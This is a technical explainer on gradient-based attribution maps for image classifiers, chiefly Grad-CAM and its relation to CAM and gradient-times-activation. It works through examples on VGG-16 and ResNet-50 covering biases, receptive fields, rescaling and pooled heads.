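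In a network without biases, the products therefore add up to the class score at every layer, and the maps at different layers divide that score in different ways.

### What biases change

A bias doesn't scale with the activations, so the scaling argument fails when the head has one. If the linear head in the example had a bias of 1, the score would be 7, but the products would still add up to 6. Only pooling and one linear layer follow ResNet-50's last block, so the products there add up to the class score minus that class's bias.

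In a deeper head, the effect of a bias also passes through the later layers. Srinivas and Fleuret treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. With these extra inputs, the network has no biases in the ordinary sense, and the proof applies again:

y^c = Σ G^k_ij · A^k_ij + Σ_b b · ∂y^c/∂b

They state this for the whole network. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) extends it to every inner layer, where the second sum covers only the biases of later layers. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, these are the 4,096 biases in each of the first two fully connected layers and the class's single bias.

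Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which the biases supply the entire output. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the output of 1 comes entirely from the first 1 in the formula, which is a bias. The derivative there is zero, so gradient times input is also zero.

The bias part also varies from image to image, because each image activates different ReLUs. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* cites an experiment in which a network's bias term alone was enough to classify more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing among the hundred classes. A map that leaves out the biases can therefore omit information about the class.

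After training, batch normalization subtracts a stored mean and adds a learned shift, which together act as a further constant bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

Grabska-Barwińska measured the effect on a photograph of a gazelle. ResNet-50 gave the gazelle class a score of 18.3, but the sums of the products at its various layers were far from this value and often negative. Grabska-Barwińska then gradually reduced the biases to zero while retraining the network, and it kept more than 99% of its performance. In the retrained network, the products added up to 20.2 at every layer, exactly its score for the class. VGG-16, which has no batch normalization, depends much less on its biases. Setting them to zero without retraining lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and hardly changed the maps.

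An exact sum did not make the maps much more useful. Grabska-Barwińska tested them by removing the pixels that a map ranked lowest until the classification changed. The more pixels could be removed, the better the map had identified the unimportant parts of the image. To correct for the shape of the maps, Grabska-Barwińska also removed pixels according to maps of other images. For ResNet-50, removing the biases improved the signed maps, but the best maps of absolute values did about as well as before. In VGG-16, gradient-times-activation maps did better than maps of the bias contributions at every layer. These results suggest that an incomplete sum is not the main problem with a map, at least by this test. Removing the biases doesn't restore the missing part of the original network's score, because retraining without them produces a different network.

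A map with one entry per input cannot fully describe the function a network computes. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that even a linear function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a constant), while the map has only D entries.

### Gradient times input

At the input layer, the activations are the pixel values, and the product of each activation and its gradient is called gradient times input. Summing this product over the three colour channels gives a 224 × 224 map for VGG-16. The sum of the map's values differs from the class score by the contributions of all the network's biases.

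After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so each product is either zero or has the sign of its derivative. In VGG-16's input, however, a pixel darker than the average colour has negative values, so positive derivatives give it a negative attribution. This is correct relative to the average-colour baseline, but it can surprise someone who expects the map to show what would raise the score.

In Grabska-Barwińska's tests on VGG-16, gradient times input did worse than the absolute values of the plain gradient. The best map for VGG-16 averaged over all the layers except the input, and the best for ResNet-50 averaged over the top two layers. Draelos and Carin see a further advantage in using an inner layer, because the map then involves no multiplication with the input image.

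### From grid cells to pixels

A map from an inner layer has one value per grid cell, and viewers want to know which part of the photograph each cell represents. VGG-16 has four max-pooling layers before its last convolutional layers, and each one halves the grid's width and height, so neighbouring cells are 2 · 2 · 2 · 2 = 16 pixels apart in the image. The 14 × 14 map therefore spans 14 · 16 = 224 pixels, the full width of the image. Software enlarges the map to this size and lays it over the photograph, which makes each cell look like a summary of its own 16 × 16 square.

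At 196 × 196 pixels, each cell's receptive field is much larger. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width. It starts at one pixel, and each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of the layer's input. A 3 × 3 convolution therefore adds two steps and a 2 × 2 pooling adds one:

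| Block of VGG-16 | Step in pixels | Added by convolutions | Added by pooling | Width so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 4 | 44 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 × 16 = 48 | 8 | 100 |
| 5, before pooling | 16 | 3 × 32 = 96 | | 196 |

The 196-pixel-wide field covers the cell's own 16-pixel square and another 90 pixels on every side. For cells near the edge, part of the field lies in the zero padding around the image. The fields of two neighbouring cells overlap in 180 of their 196 pixels.

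For ResNet-50, the cells are 32 pixels apart, and Araujo and colleagues calculate a receptive field of 483 pixels. By their formula, each of the 49 cells can depend on every pixel of a 224 × 224 image, so the top-left cell's activation could in principle result from something in the bottom-right corner.

The proof of the sum shows how the score divides exactly among the cells of the grid, but it doesn't show which pixels produced the activations in a cell.

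In practice, pixels near the centre of a receptive field matter more because they can affect the activation by more paths through the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence follows a bell curve and covers only a fraction of the full field. It is therefore reasonable to place a cell's value at the centre of its field, although the cell's influence still extends beyond its square.

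Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, report that deep networks can depart even further from the simple picture in which each cell reflects its own square of the image. They altered an image in up to 500 small steps to push one cell's activations towards zero, then recorded which pixels had changed, and repeated this for other cells. In ResNet-101, some cells of the 7 × 7 grid depended on a small part of a bear, such as an ear, while others depended on much of its body and the background. In face recognition networks, the cells of a shallower network stayed close to their own squares, but in deeper networks, cells at the top of the grid drew on the centre of the face. Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarged maps can mislead. However, they show only a few example images, and the pixels that most easily suppress an activation are not necessarily the ones that produced it. Their evidence therefore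 shows that a cell can depend on distant pixels, but gives little idea of how often this changes what a map appears to show.

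## How Grad-CAM computes its map

Grad-CAM gives each activation map a single weight, the average derivative of the class score with respect to that map's activations, and adds up the weighted maps. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for use on existing networks, without changing or retraining them. Grad-CAM's predecessor, CAM, works only on networks with a pooled head.

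For VGG-16 and a class c, the whole calculation is short:

```
scores, A = forward(image)              # 1,000 scores; A: 512 × 14 × 14
G = gradient of scores[c] w.r.t. A      # 512 × 14 × 14
alpha = average of G over positions     # 512
M = sum over k of alpha[k] * A[k]       # 14 × 14
M = max(M, 0)                           # 14 × 14 (the ReLU)
if max(M) > 0: M = M / max(M)           # 14 × 14, values from 0 to 1
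M = bilinear_resize(M)                  # 224 × 224
picture = 0.5 * photo + 0.5 * colour(M) # 3 × 224 × 224
```

The same steps apply to the two-channel example from the previous section. Its arrays were A^1 = [[2, 0], [4, 1]], A^2 = [[0, 3], [1, 2]], G^1 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and G^2 = [[0, 2], [0, −4]], and the class score was 6.

### From the class score to the channel weights

The software saves the chosen layer's activations during the forward pass, which also produces the class scores. Grad-CAM uses the activations after the ReLU.

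Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Later layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers at the end don't preserve position. In both VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older classifier, they found that maps from earlier layers located the object progressively less well. They attributed this to the smaller receptive fields in those layers, which pick up only local features. Maps from the last convolutional layer are coarse, because 14 × 14 cells have to cover the whole image.

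The backward pass runs from the class score through the head to the chosen layer and gives G. Grad-CAM needs no further runs of the network. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that it is typically ten times as efficient as methods that classify many masked or cropped copies of the image.

The next step averages each channel's derivatives over the H × W positions:

α_k = (1 / HW) Σ_i Σ_j G^k_ij

In VGG-16, averaging the derivatives within each channel turns 100,352 derivatives into 512 channel weights. In the example, the weights are (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1 and (0 + 2 + 0 − 4)/4 = −0.5.

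If every activation in a channel rises by the same small amount, the score changes by that amount times the sum of the channel's derivatives, which is HW times the channel weight α_k. Raising all four activations of the first channel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1 · 4 · 1 = 0.4, and doing the same in the second channel lowers it by 0.2. Selvaraju and colleagues describe α_k as a "partial linearization" of the head and treat it as the importance of the channel for the class. Grad-CAM keeps one slope per channel instead of the separate slope for each activation in the full linear approximation.

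Averaging discards the positions of the derivatives. In the first channel, only the top-left activation affects the score, but all four activations get a weight of 1. In the second channel, the derivatives 2 and −4 partly cancel. If they were 4 and −4, the weight would be zero and the channel would contribute nothing to the map, however strongly its activations affected the score.

### The evidence for averaging

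Selvaraju and colleagues tested several variants of the calculation on the ImageNet localization task. They drew a box around the largest connected area above 15% of the map's maximum and counted an image as an error if either the network's top class or the box was wrong.

| Calculation | Localization error |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| Largest derivative in each channel instead of the average | 59.96% |
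| Absolute values of the derivatives before averaging | 58.19% |
| Backward pass with the guided backpropagation rule | 59.14% |
| Backward pass with the DeconvNet rule | 83.95% |
| No ReLU after the weighted sum | 74.98% |

The Grad-CAM paper favors averaging the derivatives over taking their maximum because a maximum is less robust to noise. The measured difference is only 0.31 percentage points, so the argument for averaging depends more on how the maps look. None of the variants keeps each derivative at its own position, so the test doesn't show whether averaging is better than not averaging.

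Taking absolute values lowers the error slightly, even though a channel that counts against the class then adds to the map. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the signs because the maps with absolute values looked a bit worse and most ImageNet images contain objects of only one class. A map of such an image can score well by covering the main object, whatever class someone asks about. For the same reason, the small gain from the guided backpropagation rule is a poor argument for it, and they found that the rule made the maps less specific to the class. The large rise in error with the DeconvNet rule is more informative, and Selvaraju and colleagues conclude from it that negative gradients help to tell classes apart.

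Birchfield credits the averaging with smoothing out pixel-level noise. In his white-square experiment, the Grad-CAM map peaked on the square in all the marked test images, slightly more often than the saliency map did. On clean images, the Grad-CAM map peaked on the empty corner 92% of the time, far more often than the saliency map did. These results don't isolate the effect of averaging, since Grad-CAM also uses a different layer and multiplies by the activations. It is also debatable whether a peak on an empty corner is a success, since nothing there contributes to the prediction.

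### The weighted sum and the ReLU

Grad-CAM then multiplies each activation map by its channel weight and adds up the results at each position:

S_ij = Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij

For VGG-16, the weighted sum combines 512 maps into a single 14 × 14 map. In the example, 1 · A^1 − 0.5 · A^2 gives [[2, −1.5], [3.5, 0]]. The four values add to 4, not to the class score of 6, so this map doesn't divide the score among the positions as the gradient-times-activation map does. Its largest value is at the bottom left, where both derivatives are zero.

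The sum doesn't show which channels were responsible. The 0 at the bottom right comes from contributions of 1 and −1 that cancel, so it looks the same as a position where nothing was active. Selvaraju and colleagues recovered some of this information from the channel weights. They used an existing method to name the concept each channel responds to, then listed the concepts for the five highest and five lowest weights. For a VGG-16 trained to recognise places, the highest weights for the class "book-store" belonged to channels for concepts such as books and shelves, and the lowest to channels for sky, road, water and cars.

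A channel's weight measures how sensitive the class score is to that channel, but the channel affects the map only where it is active. If a photograph of a bookshop contains no sky, the sky channel is probably close to zero everywhere, so its strongly negative weight hardly changes the map.

The final ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, so the −1.5 at the top right of the example becomes 0 and the map is [[2, 0], [3.5, 0]]. Selvaraju and colleagues want the map to show only what supports the class, and they expect negative positions to belong to other classes in the image. A zero in the final map can mean that a position had no effect, that its effects cancelled, or that it counted against the class.

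Without the ReLU, the localization error rises by 15.3 percentage points. The way the map is rescaled is a more likely cause than the one Selvaraju and colleagues give, which is confusion between classes that occur in the same image. Their explanation fits poorly with their remark that most ImageNet images contain only one class. Negative values would also fall below the 15% threshold, so leaving them in shouldn't by itself change the boxes much. But if the software moves the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, the example without the ReLU becomes [[0.7, 0], [1, 0.3]]. The bottom-right cell, whose weighted sum was zero, is now well above the threshold and would end up inside the box.

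### Rescaling

The values in the map have no natural upper limit, so they need to be rescaled to fit the fixed range of a colour scale. In a short version of the paper with the same main title, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) write only that the map "is normalized for visualization". One obvious method is to divide the map by its maximum, which is 3.5 in the example and gives [[0.57, 0], [1, 0]]. Another is to subtract the minimum and then divide by the range, which gives the same result here because the minimum is zero.

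The two rules differ when no cell is zero. Suppose the map is [[4, 5], [6, 5]]. Dividing by the maximum gives [[0.67, 0.83], [1, 0.83]], but subtracting the minimum and then dividing by the new maximum gives [[0, 0.5], [1, 0.5]]. In the second result, the top-left corner looks irrelevant, although its original value is two thirds of the largest.

Both rules discard the overall magnitude of the map's values. Suppose the bus class has channel weights of 0.01 and −0.005, a hundredth of those in the example. Its map after the ReLU is [[0.02, 0], [0.035, 0]], and rescaling it gives the same picture as before. The strongest colour marks the largest value in a map, however small that value is. The same colour in the maps of two images, or of two classes for one image, can therefore stand for very different values. The only map that looks weak after rescaling is one with no positive values. Software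 has to handle that case separately to avoid dividing by a maximum of zero.

Grad-CAM can produce a clear map for a class even when the network gives that class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.4 to about 10^−20. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the dog and the cat, respectively.

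They take this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to such alterations. It also shows that a clear map for a class doesn't mean the network gives that class a high probability. The softmax partly explains this. A probability of 10^−20 means that the boxer score was about 46 points below the airliner score, since exp(−46) is about 10^−20. A rise in the airliner score alone could have produced that gap. Rescaling the boxer map then hides any drop in its values.

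The map's values before rescaling can be useful. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues used the maximum of each map to decide which of a network's five top-ranked classes were in the image. This works only with the original values, because every rescaled map has a maximum of 1. To compare two classes by eye, one can divide both maps by the same number, such as the larger of the two maxima, and print that number next to the colour scale. With 3.5 as the common divisor, the bus map in the example would be almost uniformly dark.

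### Upsampling and colour

Bilinear interpolation enlarges the 14 × 14 map to 224 × 224. It places each cell's value at the cell's centre and gives every pixel a weighted average of the four nearest values, with more weight for closer ones. The point where the example's four cells meet gets (0.57 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.39.

The enlarged map has 50,176 values, but they all come from the original 196. The smooth slopes between bright and dark areas come from the interpolation, and their position doesn't show where an object ends. A bright area can extend beyond the object just because the neighbouring cell's centre lies far outside the object. The grid is too coarse for thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to train a network that outlines objects, it missed some bicycles, and they suspect the low resolution was the cause.

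The ReLU should come before the interpolation, because negative cells would otherwise lower the interpolated values around them. In the example, the middle point would be (2 − 1.5 + 3.5 + 0)/4 = 1 instead of 1.375 before rescaling.

Finally, a colour scale turns each value into a colour, giving a 3 × 224 × 224 picture, which the software blends with the photograph. The pseudocode blends the two equally, but other blends are possible. Blending makes it easy to see which object lies under a bright area, but it also mixes the photograph's colours with the map's, so a viewer can no longer read off exact values. The meaning of the colours is also a convention. In the paper's opening figure, red marks high values in the Grad-CAM maps for ResNet, while blue marks evidence for the class in the neighbouring maps, which are made by covering parts of the image.

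### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map can show that the cat in a photograph matters for the class "tiger cat", but it is too coarse to show whether the stripes or the ears matter. Selvaraju and colleagues add this detail by multiplying the map, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. They multiply each of the three colour channels from guided backpropagation by the same 224 × 224 Grad-CAM map, so the result is 3 × 224 × 224.

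Suppose guided backpropagation gives 0.6 to both a pixel on one of the cat's stripes and a pixel on the edge of the dog's ear, while the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" has the values 0.9 and 0.05 at those pixels. Multiplying the two maps gives 0.54 and 0.03, so the stripe stays visible and the ear almost disappears. A pixel on a plain patch of the cat's fur, with 0.9 in the Grad-CAM map but only 0.02 from guided backpropagation, gets 0.018 and almost disappears too. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried DeconvNet in place of guided backpropagation and got similar pictures with more artefacts.

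Guided backpropagation mostly redraws edges and hardly depends on the class, so nearly all the class information in Guided Grad-CAM comes from the coarse Grad-CAM map, which determines which regions of the edge image are emphasised. The Grad-CAM paper interprets the stripes in the result as features that matter for recognising a tiger cat, but stripes in an emphasised region would appear whether or not the network used them. The fine detail also added little when the paper compared both methods with maps made by covering parts of the image. The rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.254 for Grad-CAM alone.

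### The map from negated gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues also propose a map of the evidence against a class. They reverse the sign of every derivative before averaging, which reverses the sign of every channel weight, and leave the other steps as they are:

M^−_ij = ReLU(−Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij)

The dimensions stay the same at every step. The new map contains exactly what the ReLU removed from the ordinary one, so no position can be bright in both. In the example, the new map is [[0, 1.5], [0, 0]]. Rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 makes the evidence against the class, which had a maximum of 1.5, look as strong as the evidence for it, which had a maximum of 3.5.

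Selvaraju and colleagues call these maps counterfactual explanations. They expect that removing the highlighted regions would make the network more confident in the class, and they illustrate the idea with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The calculation doesn't remove anything, so the expectation needs a separate check, and it fails in the example. The map highlights the top right, where only the second channel is active, with a value of 3. Setting that activation to zero lowers the score from 6 to 0. The activation that counts against the class is the 2 at the bottom right, where the map shows nothing. The mistake comes from averaging the derivatives, because the strong negative one at the bottom right gives the whole channel a negative weight.

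Confidence also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose the dog in a photograph raises the dog score and leaves the cat score unchanged. Removing the dog would make "cat" more probable, but we would not expect the negated map for "cat" to highlight the dog, because the map uses only the derivatives of the cat score.

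## When Grad-CAM equals other gradient maps

At the last block of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and gradient-times-activation give the same map, and both match the older CAM map, because the pooled head averages each activation map to one number and then applies a single linear layer. With other heads, the maps can differ a great deal.

### CAM from a pooled head

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived CAM by changing the order of a sum. Let w_k be the weight that connects channel k to class c. Without a bias, the class score is

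y^c = Σ_k w_k · (1/HW) Σ_i Σ_j A^k_ij

The terms of a finite sum can be added in any order. Adding over the channels first gives

y^c = (1/HW) Σ_i Σ_j (Σ_k w_k · A^k_ij)

The part in brackets has one value per position, and these values form the CAM map:

M_ij = Σ_k w_k · A^k_ij

The average of the CAM map is the class score. The activations from the earlier example, A^1 = [[2, 0], [4, 1]] and A^2 = [[0, 3], [1, 2]], average 1.75 and 1.5. A pooled head with weights 4 and −2 therefore gives a score of 4 · 1.75 − 2 · 1.5 = 4. The CAM map is 4A^1 − 2A^2 = [[8, −6], [14, 0]], which also averages 4.

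Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had almost no effect on accuracy. If a network has a bias, the score is the average of the map plus the bias, which isn't tied to any position in the map.

The exchange doesn't work for VGG-16, where ReLUs separate the fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the fully connected layers of the networks they wanted to explain with a convolutional layer of 1,024 filters and a pooled head, then trained the modified networks further on ImageNet. This raised the top-1 classification error of their VGG network from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's error rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. Grad-CAM avoids this loss of accuracy because it works on the original network.

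CAM takes very little compute when a network already has a pooled head. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) points out that averaging and then applying the linear layer is equivalent to applying the linear layer at every position and then averaging. Applying the layer at every position is a 1 × 1 convolution. In ResNet-50, it turns the 2,048 × 7 × 7 activations into 1,000 × 7 × 7 values, which are the CAM maps of all 1,000 classes. This requires no backward pass, whereas the general method needs a separate one for each class.

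### The gradient of a pooled head

In a pooled head, each activation enters the score only through its channel's average. Raising A^k_ij by a small amount raises that average by 1/HW of the amount, and the linear layer multiplies the result by w_k. The derivative is therefore the same at every position:

G^k_ij = w_k / (HW)

Grad-CAM averages HW copies of this number, so the channel weight α_k is also w_k/(HW). It follows that

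Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij = Σ_k G^k_ij · A^k_ij = (1/HW) Σ_k w_k · A^k_ij

The left side is the Grad-CAM map before its ReLU, the middle is the gradient-times-activation map, and the right side is the CAM map divided by HW. In the example, every entry of G^1 is 1 and every entry of G^2 is −0.5. Both gradient maps are [[2, −1.5], [3.5, 0]], which is a quarter of the CAM map. Dividing each map by its maximum makes all three identical.

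Draelos and Carin prove that all three maps are equal and name ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks with such heads. To compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM, they had to use variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, because the two methods would otherwise have given identical maps.

The images are identical only if the software processes the maps the same way afterwards. Grad-CAM applies a ReLU but the CAM formula does not, and programs also differ in how they rescale the result.

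The equality also holds only for the activations that go directly into the pooling. In ResNet-50, these are the outputs of the last block. The last convolution in that block comes before batch normalization, the addition of the block's input and a ReLU. The ReLU blocks the gradient at some positions, so the derivatives with respect to that convolution's outputs generally vary with position.

With a pooled head, the derivatives are the trained weights divided by HW, so they don't depend on the image. For a given class, Grad-CAM therefore gives each channel the same weight in every photograph. Differences between positions in a map, and between the maps of two photographs, come entirely from the activations.

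### The missing factor of 1/HW

Published derivations treat the factor differently, so they can seem to contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues call the pooling an average but write it as a plain sum. Their map therefore sums to the class score, whereas with a true average its mean equals the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues include the factor 1/(HW) in the score but then state that α_k = w_k, which is too large by a factor of HW. In their appendix, they prove that w_k is the sum of the channel's derivatives, not the average, and note that normalizing the map removes the constant. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* keeps the factor throughout and reaches w_k/(HW). *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (2024) also derives the factor but then explicitly ignores it.

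None of this affects a rescaled map, but it does change the raw values. For ResNet-50 with a 224 × 224 image, HW is 49, so a CAM value of 49 corresponds to a Grad-CAM value of 1. A 448 × 448 image produces a 14 × 14 grid, which makes each derivative a quarter as large. Anyone who applies a fixed threshold to raw Grad-CAM maps would have to account for this.

### More layers after the pooling

Grad-CAM and the gradient-times-activation map also agree for any deeper head that begins with global average pooling. Write F_k for the average of channel k. If the rest of the head receives only these averages, the chain rule gives

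G^k_ij = (1/HW) · ∂y^c/∂F_k

The right side doesn't contain i or j, so the derivative is again the same at every position in the channel. It can now change from image to image, because ReLUs after the pooling may switch on or off. CAM is no longer defined, since no single weight connects a channel to the class.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produced nearly identical maps in an experiment on malware classification. In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) converted malicious programs into images and trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to sort them into 17 families. The network's head consists of global average pooling, a 256-unit layer with a ReLU, and an output layer. On maps scaled from 0 to 1, the two methods differed by 4 × 10⁻⁸ on average and by at most 3 × 10⁻⁷.

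The pooling explains the close match between the maps better than their small size. It makes the two maps exactly equal in theory, and rounding in 32-bit arithmetic would account for the differences of about one part in ten million. Bhavikatti and Stamp attribute the match to the small 7 × 7 size of the maps, and suggest that HiResCAM distributes attention slightly more finely. But a small grid isn't enough by itself, because the two methods disagreed on the 2 × 2 grid of the earlier example, where each position had its own weight.

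The same reasoning applies to networks that produce an embedding, a list of numbers for comparing images, instead of class scores. *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* considers a head with average pooling and a linear layer. The score for a class is the sum of the embedding's entries, each multiplied by a number for that class. The derivative of this score with respect to a channel's activations is again the same at every position.

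### The covariance between gradients and activations

For heads without global average pooling, the difference between the two maps' totals has a simple formula. Take one channel, and let a bar denote an average over its HW positions. The products of gradient and activation add up to HW times their average:

Σ_i Σ_j G^k_ij · A^k_ij = HW · mean(G^k · A^k)

Grad-CAM, before its ReLU, multiplies every activation by the average derivative, so its total for the channel is

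Σ_i Σ_j α_k · A^k_ij = HW · mean(G^k) · mean(A^k)

The average of a product minus the product of the averages is the covariance, here taken over the positions of one image. Subtracting the second total from the first therefore gives

Σ_i Σ_j G^k_ij · A^k_ij − Σ_i Σ_j α_k · A^k_ij = HW · Cov(G^k, A^k)

The covariance is positive if the channel tends to be more active where its derivative is higher. Grad-CAM's total for the channel is then too low compared with the sum of the products. In the original example, G^1 was [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and G^2 was [[0, 2], [0, −4]], and the formula gives:

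| | Sum of products | Grad-CAM total | Covariance | HW × covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | −2 | −3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | | 2 |

The covariances account for the whole gap between Grad-CAM's total and the class score. With a pooled head, G^k is constant, so the covariances are zero and the totals agree.

Maps with equal totals can still differ. Suppose a single channel has an activation of 1 at all four positions and the derivatives [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. The covariance is zero because the activations don't vary, so both maps add up to 4. But the gradient-times-activation map is [[4, 0], [0, 0]], while the Grad-CAM map is [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. With several channels, the covariances can also cancel, making the overall totals equal even though the two maps' totals differ within each channel.

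For the maps themselves to agree, the difference must vanish at each position separately:

Σ_k (G^k_ij − α_k) · A^k_ij = 0 for every i and j

This can happen by coincidence for a particular image. A constant derivative within each channel guarantees it for every image.

### One Grad-CAM map for different heads

Because Grad-CAM keeps only the average derivative of each channel, it can't distinguish heads that have the same averages. The head in the original example has a separate weight for each position, and Grad-CAM's channel weights for it are 1 and −0.5. The channel weights are the same for the pooled head with weights 4 and −2, and for a third head that applies those two weights to the largest activation in each channel instead of the average.

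| | Separate weight for each position | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| G^1 | [[4, 0], [0, 0]] | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | [[0, 0], [4, 0]] |
| G^2 | [[0, 2], [0, −4]] | [[−0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, −0.5]] | [[0, −2], [0, 0]] |
| Channel weights | 1 and −0.5 | 1 and −0.5 | 1 and −0.5 |
| Grad-CAM map | [[2, 0], [3.5, 0]] | [[2, 0], [3.5, 0]] | [[2, 0], [3.5, 0]] |
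| Gradient-times-activation map | [[8, 6], [0, −8]] | [[2, −1.5], [3.5, 0]] | [[0, −6], [16, 0]] |
| Change in score with the bottom left set to zero | 0 | −3.5 | −8 |
| Change in score with the top right set to zero | −6 | +1.5 | +2 |

The Grad-CAM map is brightest at the bottom left. This is correct for the average-pooled head, since that position contributes 3.5 of the 4 points. With separate weights, the score doesn't depend on that position but depends heavily on the top right, where the Grad-CAM map is zero. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM map couldn't tell which of these heads the network had. The gradient-times-activation map differs between the heads, and it gives the exact changes for the two linear ones. For max pooling it gets the directions right but overstates the sizes, because the next largest activation becomes the maximum when the largest is removed.

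*Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (2019) notes that with max pooling, Grad-CAM gives every position in a channel the same weight, even though only the channel's largest activation contributed.

The kind of pooling also influences what a network learns. Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling rewards a network for responding to every distinctive part of an object, because low activations pull the average down. With max pooling, one strong response is enough. In their GoogLeNet experiments, the two kinds of pooling gave similar classification accuracy, but average pooling located objects better. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) predicts that a map trained with average pooling will also cover background close to the object. A wide bright area may therefore result from the training as well as the formula for the map.

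### How a saliency map differs

A saliency map and a Grad-CAM map both start from derivatives of the class score, but the saliency map takes them at the pixels, ignores the values they belong to, removes their signs, and keeps the largest one at each position instead of a sum. Applying the saliency rule to the convolutional layer of the example removes the difference in layer and leaves the other three. The following steps turn the result into a Grad-CAM map for the head with separate weights:

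| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest absolute derivative at each position, as in a saliency map | [[4, 2], [0, 4]] |
| Sum of the signed derivatives instead | [[4, 2], [0, −4]] |
| Each derivative times its activation before summing | [[8, 6], [0, −8]] |
| Derivatives averaged within each channel before multiplying | [[2, −1.5], [3.5, 0]] |
| ReLU | [[2, 0], [3.5, 0]] |

The saliency rule gives the bottom right and the top left the same value, although the bottom right lowers the score by 8 and the top left raises it by 8. The equal values correctly measure sensitivity, but they don't mean that both positions support the class.

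With the pooled head, the saliency rule gives [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. A saliency map at the last block of a ResNet is also flat, for every image and class. In such a network, only a saliency map from an earlier layer or from the pixels can vary between positions.

Grad-CAM works poorly on the input pixels, where the only channels are red, green and blue. It would compute one weight for each colour and add up the three weighted grids, so the result before the ReLU would be just a weighted black-and-white version of the photograph. Grad-CAM needs a layer whose channels respond to something more specific than a colour.

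### Networks that produce the map directly

With a pooled head, the class maps are already part of the score calculation, and some researchers have designed networks that output them. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) replaces a network's pooling and fully connected classifier with 1 × 1 convolutions that produce one map per class. The average of each map is the score for that class.

Djoumessi and Berens contrast these built-in maps with CAM, which they describe as an explanation added after the fact. The contrast is weaker for ResNet-50, because moving the averaging after the linear layer doesn't change the function the network computes. The maps are the CAM maps of the trained network, and any difference in accuracy has to come from training. On chest X-rays, for example, accuracy was 0.953 for the original ResNet-50 and 0.942 for the converted one. The larger change is that training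 can now act on the maps. Djoumessi and Berens add a penalty on the maps' values, and one version pushes weak values towards zero so that the map marks fewer regions. In VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, the conversion also changes the function.

Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, go further and remove the learned weights from the head. Their feature-aligned network, FA-CNN, reserves R activation maps in the last layer for each class. The head averages over all positions of these R maps:

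y^c = (1 / (R · HW)) Σ_{k in class c} Σ_i Σ_j A^k_ij

They prove that the average of a class's R maps is its Grad-CAM map. The derivative of the score is 1/(R · HW) for every activation in the class's own maps and zero for all others, so Grad-CAM gives the R maps equal weights and the others zero weight. Farvardin and Chapman write the derivative as 1/R, which again omits the factor of 1/HW. If A^1 and A^2 from the example were the two maps of one class, their average would be [[1, 1.5], [2.5, 1.5]]. Grad-CAM would give an eighth of A^1 + A^2, or [[0.25, 0.375], [0.625, 0.375]]. Dividing either map by its maximum gives [[0.4, 0.6], [1, 0.6]].

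The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The maps come from the last layer, directly before the head.
- The activations follow a ReLU and are never negative, so Grad-CAM's own ReLU has nothing to remove.
- The derivative is that of y^c itself. FA-CNN then divides each class's score by the sum of all the scores, in place of a softmax, and the result of this division has different derivatives.

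This is a special case of the equivalence with CAM, with the weights fixed at 1/R for a class's own maps and zero for the others. The proof doesn't need the network's other new component, a modified skip connection that limits how much each layer can change the maps. Farvardin and Chapman added it so that a map stays associated with the same class through the whole network. They prove that suitably rescaled maps change by at most 1/N from one layer to the next in a network of N layers. This limit doesn't make the maps of earlier layers equal to Grad-CAM maps. In their stork example, the averaged maps and Grad-CAM agree perfectly in the last layer and closely in the middle layers, but the early maps respond partly to the grass in the background.

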